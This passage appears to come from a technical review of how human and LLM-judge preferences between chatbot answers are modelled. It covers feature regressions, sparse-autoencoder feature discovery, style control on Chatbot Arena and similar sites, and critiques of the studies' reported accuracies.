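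The weights depended partly on which language model rated the answers. On HH-RLHF, when GPT-3.5 did the rating, helpfulness had the largest weight, at 0.246 per standard deviation. When Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model, did it, the largest weight was 0.420, for how well an answer took account of the context. Sufficient detail and factuality came second and third with both models.

Go and colleagues mainly tested their models by using them to select answers, and their main text gives no accuracy on held-out human choices. Each model picked the best of 16 candidate answers, and Claude 2, an LLM from Anthropic, then judged whether the pick was better than a random candidate. On HH-RLHF, the picks of the feature model built on Flan-T5-XL won 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a standard reward model built on the same language model. On Reddit upvotes, the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%, too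 close to show which model was better. Because Claude 2 judged the picks instead of people, the feature model may have won partly by matching another LLM's judgments.

The feature model also needed less data. Two feature models trained on separate sets of pairs gave consistent scores once each had about 500 pairs, while the standard reward models diverged far more even with 10,000. A reward model trained on a small dataset is therefore a weak reference for calculating an explained share. A fixed list of features depends on what the researchers think of, but *Dataset Featurization* (2025) matched the performance of these hand-picked features with the same number of automatically generated ones.

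### Adding features to a model that reads the text

If named features contain information that a language model misses or misweighs, adding them to the model's score should improve its predictions. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tried this with six LLM judges. They assume that a judge's score for an answer, or for a pair of answers, is a rescaled version of a human score plus the effects of certain features:

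judge's score = β × human score + Σ γⱼ × (feature j)

A positive γ means the judge gives a feature more credit than people do. After estimating β and the γs from human choices, the researchers can reverse the equation to correct the judge. They began with 47 features, some counted by software and others rated by a language model, and merged those that overlapped.

On 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, including ties, people differed from all six LLM judges in three ways that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. People gave more credit than the judges did for length and for creative, engaging writing, and less for bold text. The length result conflicts with earlier work, which found that LLM judges favored long answers too much. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because their study compared individual answers, while the earlier work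 compared whole systems.

Correcting for the features improved the judges' predictions somewhat. Log loss improved on both the Arena votes and a second dataset of human ratings, while accuracy improved mainly on the Arena votes. But most of the gain came from recalibrating the judges' probabilities, which requires no features. A capable judge seems to already account for most of what these features measure, and its remaining errors seem to come more from misplaced confidence.

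The researchers also split the Arena requests into technical and non-technical ones. They found no significant gaps between people and judges on the technical requests, and suggest that the two differ mainly on subjective content. The evidence for this is weak because splitting the data makes gaps harder to detect, so the technical requests could contain gaps similar in size to those on the non-technical ones. Even on the non-technical requests, the gaps in length and creativity were no longer significant for three of the six judges, although the estimated gap in length for GPT-4.1 was almost unchanged (−0.55, compared with −0.54 for all requests).

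In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report a much larger gain from much simpler features. They trained ten language models on the text of HH-RLHF pairs, and the best reached an AUC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 72%. They then added four numbers for each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. The best model's AUC rose to 0.84 and its accuracy to 83%. Toxicity was the most useful feature on its own, raising accuracy to 78%.

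Software can compute all four numbers from text that the models had already read. They could still improve predictions, since a language model may be poor at judging features such as length. But an accuracy of 83% is 11 points above that of Bai and colleagues' much larger reward model and 12 points above that of the regression on GPT-4's two dozen comparisons. Those comparisons covered only the helpfulness part of the dataset. Toxicity may matter more in the harmlessness part, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

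Oprea and Bâra's own description of the data adds to the doubt. Preferred and rejected answers have nearly identical distributions of similarity to the prompt, and the average difference in length is about three words. Both kinds of answer are refusals in 72–73% of cases, which is itself suspiciously high for a dataset with so many ordinary requests for help. Suppose that only the preferred answer is a refusal in a share p₁ of pairs, and only the rejected answer in a share p₂. A model that knows nothing except which answers are refusals has to guess on all the other pairs, so its best possible accuracy is

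max(p₁, p₂) + ½(1 − p₁ − p₂) = ½ + ½|p₁ − p₂|

The two refusal rates differ by p₁ − p₂, which is about one point at most. Refusals alone therefore can't predict more than about 50.5% of choices, yet adding them to the text model raised its accuracy from 72% to 74%.

Oprea and Bâra reply that features that look weak on their own can be useful in combination. For example, people may like refusals of dangerous requests and dislike refusals of harmless ones, and the model includes terms that multiply the features by its representation of the text. This could explain some of the gain, but the text-only model also received both the request and the refusal. The pattern across the ten models is also odd. The strongest model gained 0.10 in AUC and the two GPT-2 models gained 0.07, but the weakest models should have benefited most if the features supplied information that the text models lacked.

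An 11-point rise in accuracy on 8,550 test pairs is too large to be due to chance. The improvement may come from the extra trainable weights, from a difference in how the two versions were trained, or from information about the labels leaking into the features. Retraining the augmented model with the feature values shuffled between answers would help distinguish these possibilities, because shuffling removes the information in the features but keeps the extra weights. Until someone reproduces the result with such a check, the safer estimate of how accurately models of this kind predict choices in HH-RLHF is 72%, not 83%.

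## Regressions on features discovered from the data

Researchers who write a list of features in advance can only measure the qualities they thought of. Li and colleagues' 29 properties cover clarity, humour, length and errors, but none records whether an answer recommends eco-friendly products. Movva and colleagues searched the Community Alignment data for ways in which answers differ, and found that stressing sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points on average. A single list also suits some requests better than others. Suggesting how to adapt a recipe may matter on a cooking forum, for example, but is irrelevant to a dispute with a landlord.

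Discovery methods find candidate features in the preference pairs, then use those features to predict the choices. One approach compresses the differences between answers into a few numbers, then labels what each number represents. Another asks a language model to read the pairs and propose reasons for the choices.

### Naming the differences between embeddings

Movva and colleagues first use a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers then subtract B's embedding from A's. The result contains a lot of information about how the answers differ, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning.

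They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each difference into 32 numbers and reconstructs an approximation of the original from them. On average, only about four of the 32 are nonzero for a given pair. Because so few are used for each pair, each number tends to represent a recognisable contrast, such as whether an answer uses emojis. A positive value means answer A has more of the quality, a negative value means B does, and zero means they don't differ on it. They train a separate network for each dataset without the preference labels, so the 32 features describe how the answers differ, including in ways that may not affect which answer people prefer.

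The researchers describe each feature in words by showing GPT-5 five pairs with large values of the feature and asking what distinguishes the two answers. They repeat this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. The correlation between these judgments and the feature's values measures how well the description matches the feature. The researchers keep a feature only if the correlation for its best description is statistically significant after correction for the number of features. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so some accepted descriptions may match their features only loosely. On Chatbot Arena, 22 of the 32 features passed.

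The last step estimates each feature's effect on people's choices:

P(A preferred) = σ( α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count )

Including the word count keeps the regression from attributing the effect of length to another feature. The researchers use this model to calculate how much a feature changes an answer's chance of winning when both answers are the same length.

### Prediction on five datasets

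Movva and colleagues fitted a single logistic regression on all 32 features and compared it with a regression on the full embeddings and with a reward model trained on the same dataset. The table gives the AUC of each.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
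| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit upvotes | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The average share is 84% when measured against the full embeddings instead of the reward model. The regression uses the features' numerical values, not their descriptions, so these shares include any predictive information missing from the descriptions.

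The share is highest on Chatbot Arena partly because the reward model predicts preferences less well there than on any other dataset. The features predict Reddit upvotes slightly better than they predict Chatbot Arena preferences, but the reward model outperforms them by much more on Reddit.

The average gap between the 32 features and the reward model is 0.094. About two thirds of that gap (0.063) remains when the regression uses the full embeddings, so compressing 1,536 numbers into 32 accounts for only the other third. A regression on embeddings can only add up differences between the two answers, while a reward model can also learn that the same quality helps in reply to one request and hurts in another.

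The 30% share on HH-RLHF is only weak evidence that people's preferences in that dataset are hard to describe. Movva and colleagues suggest that simple rules explain some datasets less well than others, but even the full embeddings achieve only 51% of the reward model's gain on HH-RLHF, so much of the loss occurs before anyone tries to name a feature. Sharma and colleagues' regression on GPT-4's two dozen comparisons came within a point of a reward model on the helpfulness part of the same dataset. Their result doesn't cover requests for harmful content, where a refusal may be the better answer.

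The figures apply mainly to open-ended tasks because Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) did the same in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, where they applied the method to LLM judges' choices. They explain that choices on such prompts depend mainly on correctness, which this kind of feature is unlikely to capture. For example, two solutions to 17 × 24 that are identical except for their final answers, 408 and 398, would probably have nearly identical embeddings, so a regression on those embeddings could miss which solution is correct.

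### Features with opposite effects

In dataset after dataset, people favour direct, on-topic answers, and they prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, being direct and on-topic raises an answer's chance of winning by 36 points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers it by 48.

Most other preferences depend on the dataset. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose twelve features general enough to occur in several of them and had an LLM judge look for these features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on Chatbot Arena but has the largest negative effect of the twelve features in PRISM. Reddit readers like answers that take a critical stance and emphasise negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators dislike them.

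The strongest preference on Chatbot Arena is against refusals, which lower an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the chance of winning by 14 points. To test how the Arena preference affects training, the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts.

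Opposite effects can come from differences in the requests and answers, not only from differences in the groups' tastes. For example, the dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment probably has little to do with politics, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left. In the examples the researchers print, sustainability is irrelevant to the request. One user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event and is told to rent or buy second-hand for the sake of the environment. Annotators might prefer the same advice if the user had asked how to dress sustainably.

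A single model for all five datasets would average out such opposite effects, but a separate model for each dataset has fewer pairs to estimate its weights from.

### Shared and domain-specific weights

*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) combines the two approaches by splitting each weight into a part shared by all domains and a part specific to one domain. The study used 800 pairs from each of eight domains. Five come from Reddit: general questions, travel, food, legal advice, and "Picks" (book and film recommendations). The others are Software, from the programming site Stack Overflow; PKU, a dataset about safety; and UltraFeedback, a set of general requests.

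In the six forum domains, the labels come from upvotes on comments. The preferred comment has at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, was posted later, and has a similar length. Requiring the later post keeps a comment from winning only because more people had time to see it. Matching on length removes one of the most common predictors, so the remaining choices should be harder to predict. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, but the researchers include this dataset in their averages for human preferences.

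The method has four steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, reads small batches of pairs with the preferred answers marked and proposes ten concepts per batch that might explain the choices. Merging duplicates leaves 624 concepts, of which 75 turned up in at least half of the domains and count as shared.
2. The same model picks out the concepts relevant to each request and rates the two answers on them. It either compares the answers directly, giving +1, −1 or 0, or scores each answer separately from 1 to 7, in which case the feature is the difference between the scores.
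3. A logistic regression learns the weights.
4. The researchers read the explanation off the weights.

For domain d, the weights are

weights(d) = b + s(d)

where b is the shared part and s(d) is the adjustment for that domain. The fitting procedure minimises

Σ over domains [ loss with b + s(d) + α × loss with b alone ] + penalties on the sizes of b and s(d)

The second loss term trains the shared weights to predict reasonably well by themselves, so the model can handle a new domain by setting s(d) to zero. The penalties push most weights to exactly zero. In a typical setting, about 18 shared concepts kept a nonzero weight for human choices, along with an average of 27 weights specific to each domain.

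The model predicted an average of 65.5% of held-out human choices when Gemini compared the answers and 66.0% when it scored them separately. Leaving out UltraFeedback lowers these averages to 64.6% and 65.3%. The strongest LLM judge, which combined eight runs of a Gemini model with ten example pairs in each, also scored 66.0%. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored about the same after further training on the pairs. If either score is taken as the limit of what can be predicted, the concepts explain nearly all of it. But Llama was trained on fewer than 3,000 pairs, and a model with more data might find patterns that both the judge and Llama miss.

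The concepts predicted between 78% and 85% of the choices made by nine versions of LLM judges. The judges' choices were more predictable than people's partly because Calderon and colleagues dropped pairs where a judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places, which happened 10–30% of the time. They did not filter the human data this way. A language model also rated the concepts, so the ratings may fit other language models' judgments better than people's.

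The concepts predicted only about 70% of the choices of two reward models, even though these models always give the same text the same score. Inconsistency therefore doesn't explain every hard-to-predict case. Here, the errors must come from the concepts, how they were measured, or the simple additive model.

Much of what the model learned carried over to new domains. When the researchers trained it on seven domains and tested it on the eighth, it predicted 62.9% of human choices with comparisons and 63.3% with separate scores. Its gain over chance was 83% of the gain it achieved when trained on pairs from every domain.

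### Software and legal questions against travel and book recommendations

Calderon and colleagues also report accuracy for each domain, which Li and colleagues didn't do for their types of request. The table shows the accuracy of the strongest LLM judge, the further-trained Llama and both versions of the concept model.

| Domain | Concepts, compared | Concepts, scored separately | LLM judge | Llama 3.1 |
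|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 70.8% | 63.8% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Legal | 62.3% | 71.2% | 66.2% | 72.7% |
| Travel | 66.1% | 68.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% |
| Picks | 67.1% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Food | 61.2% | 68.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| General | 63.9% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| PKU (safety) | 61.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 60.4% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4's choices) | 71.6% | 71.3% | 70.1% | 64.5% |

Software and Legal have more checkable answers than Travel and Picks, although all four domains include requests for advice. When Gemini compared the two answers on each concept, average accuracy was just under 67% for both pairs of domains. When it scored each answer separately, average accuracy was 67.5% for Software and Legal and 64.9% for Travel and Picks. Changing the rating method lowered accuracy for Software by seven points and raised it for Legal by nine, so the order of the domains depends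 heavily on how the concepts are rated.

The models that read the text directly are more accurate on Software and Legal than on Travel and Picks. The LLM judge averages 69% on the first two and 64% on the others, and Llama averages 72% and 66%. This is some evidence that forum votes on the more checkable questions are easier to predict. With 400 pairs per domain, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 to 2.5 points, so these gaps are only a little larger than chance could produce. Both models also judged pairs from the same four domains, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The highest achievable accuracy may also differ by domain, but nobody measured how consistently readers would vote on the same pair.

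### Why accuracy received no weight

The largest shared weights for people's votes were on depth of knowledge, confidence, expertise, clarity and authority. Accuracy and factuality were among the most important shared concepts for GPT-4o as a judge but had no shared weight for people. Calderon and colleagues suggest that forum readers are less able than language models to check an answer's content and favour answers that sound expert.

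That explanation is plausible, but a zero weight doesn't show that people ignore mistakes. When several concepts overlap, the penalty tends to keep one or two and drop the rest, so the weights on "expertise" or "depth of knowledge" may include the effect of accuracy. Accuracy also has a weight specific to Picks, where it ranks among the ten strongest concepts. And the zero weight applies to Gemini's rating of accuracy, which may be wrong.

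The ratings are noisy for other concepts too. Six people rated a sample of pairs on the same concepts, and their average agreement with each other was a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People evidently differ about which of two comments shows more authority or clarity. Gemini's agreement with their majority was 0.33, so by that standard it is an adequate substitute for a human rater.

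One test suggests that the weights still capture something about human choices. When a Gemini judge's choice depended on the order of the answers, the researchers asked it again, using the four concepts that mattered most to people relative to the judge. Its agreement with people on these pairs rose by 5.2 points, versus 1.8 points with four random concepts.

### Reasons and principles written by language models

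A language model can also explain choices without a regression. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of written principles that lets an LLM reproduce people's choices. An LLM is given each pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The LLM then applies each remaining principle to the pairs. The researchers discard principles that apply to less than a tenth of the pairs, and rank the rest by how many choices each gets right minus how many it gets wrong.

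They tested this on AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. They used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o agreed with the majority about equally often with and without the principles. Because it already agreed with most of the choices without them, this result can't show how much the principles explain, so the researchers reversed all the labels. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% with principles it had extracted from them. If it had always chosen the opposite of its usual answer, it would have scored 73%, so the principles captured about 70% of the possible gain over chance. The share was about the same with 324 pairs for each step.

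Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their method with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics, and they did not capture Chatbot Arena users' preference for structured formatting. But in a regression with both sets, 21 of the principles still added significant information.

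Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o explain 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. They grouped its 4,469 distinct reasons into categories, 21 of which covered more than 89% of the reasons. GPT-4o cited clarity for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%. It cited accuracy and clarity especially often on engineering and technology, and engagement, originality and humour more often in the arts and humanities.

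The 89% measures how many of the explanations the categories cover, not how well the categories predict votes. GPT-4o was told which answer had won before it gave a reason, and a model can usually find something to praise in either answer. Fifty people who checked the explanations chose "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time, but they also knew which answer had won. To show that the 21 categories predict votes, the researchers would have to get both answers rated on each category without revealing the winner, then test whether the ratings predict votes on new pairs.

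### Discovered features against hand-made ones

*Dataset Featurization* directly compares discovered features with the 14 hand-made features used in Go and colleagues' method. To discover features, it looks for descriptions that help a language model reproduce the answers in a dataset, without using any preference labels. GPT-4 then rates the answers in each pair on the chosen features, and a simple regression uses the ratings to predict which answer is preferred.

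| Features | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on Reddit upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% |
| 14 hand-made | 68.9% | 65.9% |

With 14 features each, the discovered list predicts preferences as well as the hand-made one on Reddit but does more than three points worse on HH-RLHF. Even with 50 features, the discovered list does slightly worse there. The hand-made list was probably harder to match on HH-RLHF because it includes helpfulness, which the crowdworkers had to judge.

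More features improve prediction, but with diminishing returns. The first five achieve 75% of the gain over chance that all 50 do on HH-RLHF, and 66% on Reddit. Going from 5 features to 14 adds 0.2 to 0.4 points per feature, and going from 14 to 50 adds less than 0.1 per feature. The larger set also didn't clearly improve the model's choices when the researchers used it to pick the best of several answers.

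In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) compared several kinds of feature list on human-written arguments. Their method asks an LLM how pairs of texts differ, groups the differences into features, and uses a statistical model to score each text and discard features whose scores are unreliable. They first tested it on 200 synthetic cover letters in which they had planted 16 relevant qualities. The method found all 16, while GPT-5.4 found 13 when it read the whole collection at once.

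The second dataset came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The task was to predict which reply in each of 800 held-out pairs had done so. The 29 discovered features scored 62.6%, and the 16 that passed the reliability check scored 62.1%. An earlier set of 3,205 hand-engineered measurements scored 63.8%. Sixteen features that an LLM suggested without seeing any data scored 61.3%, and word count alone scored 59.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so the differences are too small to establish that any of these lists is better than the others.

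A longer list of features did not always predict better. Forty-two features that GPT-5.4 proposed after reading a sample of the arguments were only 59.9% accurate. Random sets of 16 features drawn from those 42 were 4.2 points less accurate than the 16 reliable features. Many of the extra features apparently described real differences between arguments that had little to do with persuasion.

Results from embeddings also suggest that the number of features isn't the main limit on prediction. Movva and colleagues found that larger autoencoders produced more redundant features and barely improved prediction. Wedgwood and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 128 features and kept the 32 that best predicted an LLM judge's choices. This raised AUC by at most 0.02 compared with training an autoencoder with only 32 features.

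Extracting features from a neural network trained on the prompts, the answers and the judge's choices produced a much larger gain. For the three judges, AUC rose from 0.61–0.66 to 0.81–0.84. However, at most six of the 32 resulting features had a description that passed the fidelity test, compared with 18 for the original method. The judges were all LLMs, and the results may differ for people.

Discovered features have so far predicted preferences little or no better than a good hand-made list, and features beyond the first dozen or so bring small gains. Discovery is more clearly useful for finding influences specific to one dataset, such as the dislike of irrelevant sustainability advice, which researchers can then add to their lists and test.

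## Votes on public chatbot comparison sites

The organisations that run chatbot comparison sites also fit feature models to people's choices. They have far more votes than most researchers, but they usually measure only a few features that software can count, such as length and bold text. They do this mainly to rank chatbots more fairly, by estimating how often each would win if its answers looked like its rivals'. They seldom report how well their models predict individual votes.

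Visitors to these sites enter their own prompts, so they know what they wanted from an answer, while a paid annotator has to guess what somebody else wanted. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes wrong answers hard to notice. Each visitor votes once, and normally nobody else judges the same pair.

### Style control

In the plain Bradley–Terry model, one chatbot's chance of beating another is the same whatever their answers look like. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, added terms for the style of the two answers, a method it calls style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* gives the model, which in this report's notation is

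P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + Σ γₖ zₖ )

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, zₖ is the difference between their answers on style feature k, and γₖ is the weight on that feature. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks chatbots by the β values from this model. Each difference is relative to the total:

zₖ = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B), then rescaled to a standard deviation of one

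Before rescaling, the length difference is 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens. LMSYS fitted the model with length and three kinds of formatting together, then with length alone and with formatting alone.

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
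| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between equally strong chatbots, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of winning. An answer of the same length with one standard deviation more of each kind of formatting (lists, headings and bold text) has a chance of just under 52%. The formatting weights are two to four times as large when the statistical model leaves out length, because longer answers also tend to have more formatting.

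These weights were large enough to change the leaderboard rankings. The table shows some of the changes, both overall and on "hard prompts", a category of more demanding requests.

| Chatbot | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
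| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS published only one set of style weights, so the changes on hard prompts don't show whether voters cared less about length on difficult requests.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, which a Gemini model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. The weight was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone, −0.043 for a negative tone and almost zero for emoji. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

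The differences look larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates don't adjust for length or for which chatbot wrote the answer, so some positive answers may have won because a stronger chatbot wrote them. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

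### Large changes in rank, small gains in prediction

A style weight can strongly affect a ranking but help little in predicting a single vote. If two chatbots are equally strong and the length differences between their answers follow a bell curve, then with a length weight of 0.249, always picking the longer answer would predict the vote correctly about 55% of the time.

The same weight has a larger effect on leaderboard rankings. Arena-style ratings use a scale on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so a weight of 0.249 corresponds to 43 points. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, on which five of the thirteen chatbots have ratings within 16 points of each other. A 43-point gain could move any of these five past the other four, although it would raise that chatbot's chance of winning a single vote against one of them by only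 about six percentage points.

Rankings also change more than predictions because a chatbot's strength in the plain model already includes the effect of its usual style. If a chatbot wins because it always writes long answers, the plain model gives it a high strength and predicts those wins correctly. Adding length to the model attributes those wins to length instead of strength, which lowers the chatbot's rank but leaves most predictions as they were. Predictions improve mainly when an answer is longer or shorter than usual for the chatbot that wrote it. Conversely, if every chatbot had the same average length but varied a lot from answer to answer, length could predict many votes without changing any chatbot's rank.

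Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 votes, excluding ties, from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. Their model estimated the strength of each of 116 chatbots and the effects of thirteen style features covering formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Adjusting for all thirteen features moved 36 chatbots by at least ten ranks. But the model's accuracy in predicting the winner changed little, from 63.5% with formatting as the only style information to 63.7% with length added and 64.2% with all thirteen features. These figures come from the same votes used to fit the model, and the paper gives no figure for a model without style features, so the full contribution of style to prediction remains unknown.

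Bold text and variety of vocabulary had the steadiest weights. An increase of one standard deviation raised an answer's odds of winning by 11% for bold text and 17% for vocabulary variety, which would turn an even chance into about 53% and 54%. Length raised the odds by 8%, less than bold text did, whereas on Arena length mattered more. The two analyses cover different languages and years and scale differences in length and formatting differently, so their weights aren't directly comparable.

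Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether the effect of one kind of formatting depends on another, for example whether bold text helps more in an answer that already has headings. Adding all ten pairs of formatting features to the model didn't improve its accuracy. At least for formatting, assuming that the features' effects add up seems to lose little accuracy.

They then sorted the prompts by type of task and estimated the formatting weights separately for each type. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 39% for advice, 28% for code, 27% for explanations and 15% for writing. The estimates for mathematics (16%) and translation (−12%) were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect was not consistently larger for either objective or open-ended tasks, since code fell between advice and writing. The sorting was crude, as it relied on French keywords that nobody had validated for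 these data and left about a third of prompts in an "other" category.

One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45% when answers were relatively short, but by only 6% when they were already long. Bold text raised the odds by 16% when the visitor voted after a single prompt, but by only 3% after a longer conversation. Formatting may impress people less once they have read more of a chatbot's writing, but people who keep talking may also have different requests or reasons for voting.

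### Accuracy and style in one model

Style control doesn't measure whether an answer is right, so an apparent preference for longer answers might be a preference for more accurate ones. Fradkin, Si and Zervas address this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* by including both accuracy and style in their model. They used 128,317 English-language votes from Arena, cast in the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They fitted the model to 115,396 votes and kept the other 12,921 for testing.

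The model has thirteen style features: length, reading ease, the numbers of headings, bold passages, bulleted lists and numbered lists, whether the answer contains a table, emoji or link, positive and negative tone, and assertive and tentative wording. An LLM judge, GLM 5.2, also scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. One answer that scored 5 gave the correct dates of China's college entrance exam for 2023 and 2024, but wrongly added that the exam usually takes place on the last weekend of June. For purely creative prompts, the accuracy score instead measures consistency and how well the answer followed instructions.

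The model assigns each answer a value to the visitor:

V = strength of the chatbot + Σ (weight × style feature) − accuracy weight × L(score)

L(score) is the loss from an answer that scores less than 10. The researchers estimated this loss separately for each score, which allows a drop from 4 to 3 to matter more than a drop from 10 to 9. Visitors can also reject both answers, an option with its own value V₀. The chance that a visitor picks A is

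P(A) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B) + e^(V₀))

Among visitors who don't reject both answers, the chance of picking A is σ(V_A − V_B), as in an ordinary feature model. A tie counts as half a vote for each.

The weights can differ between prompts and between people. The researchers described each prompt with three numbers calculated from its embedding. They couldn't track individual visitors, so they assumed that people's tastes for each style feature follow a bell curve and estimated each curve's width from all the votes.

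The table shows how often a visitor with average tastes would choose the first answer over the second on an average prompt, if the two were otherwise identical.

| First answer | Second answer | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score 10 | Accuracy score 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy score 10 | Accuracy score 5 | 62% |
| Accuracy score 7 | Accuracy score 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | Shorter | 60% |
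| Has a table | No table | 54% |

An answer loses many votes for serious errors, but it loses fewer for a small flaw than for being one standard deviation shorter. Longer answers still tend to win when both answers have the same accuracy score, so accuracy, as the judge measures it, doesn't fully explain their advantage. They may also win because they are more complete.

Accuracy matters less on prompts where the winning answers tend to be long and full of lists, tables and bold text. The first of the three numbers is high for these prompts. When it is one standard deviation above average, the penalty for inaccuracy falls by 42%, and an answer with a score of 7 beats one with a score of 3 about 64% of the time. The higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time when the number is average, and about 85% when it is one standard deviation below. The number doesn't separate objective tasks from open-ended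 ones, so the result can't show that accuracy matters more in mathematics than in advice.

The judge's mistakes probably make accuracy look less important than it is. When the researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands, a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of answers in the same band as the first judge did, but only 46% of those the first judge had rated in the middle band.

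### Fit on the test votes

Accuracy has the largest effect in the model, but the judge gave 65% of answers an accuracy score of at least 8, so many differ little. When two answers had different scores, the higher-scoring one won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The scores differed in about three fifths of the votes where the visitor didn't reject both answers. Always picking the higher-scoring answer, and guessing when the scores were equal, would therefore be right about 55% of the time.

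The full model's reported log-likelihood converts to an average log loss of 1.32 bits per test vote. A model based only on which chatbots wrote the answers scores 1.42 bits. A predictor based only on how often visitors choose the left answer, the right answer or neither would score about 1.46. Adding style, accuracy and differences in taste improves predictions, but most of the uncertainty about a single vote remains. Some of it is unavoidable under this scoring, because a tie counts as half a vote for each answer and no prediction can match both halves.

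About three quarters of the improvement over predicting votes from chatbot identity came from a simple version of the model, which keeps the weights on style and accuracy the same across prompts and people. The rest came from letting the weights vary. The predicted probabilities matched the observed vote shares fairly well, but they were somewhat too extreme for the most one-sided pairs.

The study does not report the share of votes predicted correctly or the explained share. Reward models trained on Arena votes could serve as the reference. Arena began using such models to rank chatbots in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*.

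### Simulated win rates with and without knowledge of the user

The study's best-known figures, 54% and 65%, come from a comparison of two ways to choose which chatbot's answer to show, and are not prediction accuracies. One is a hypothetical service that gets answers to each prompt from ten chatbots and shows the user the one the model scores highest. The other always shows the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. The researchers used 4,916 real prompts and 1,000 simulated users, whose tastes they drew at random from the estimated distributions.

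If the service has only the prompt and the answers, it chooses for a user with average tastes, and its choice beats Gemini's answer 54% of the time. If it also has the user's exact tastes, its choice wins 65% of the time. These percentages are averages of the model's calculated chances that the simulated user would prefer the chosen answer, and no people voted in the comparisons.

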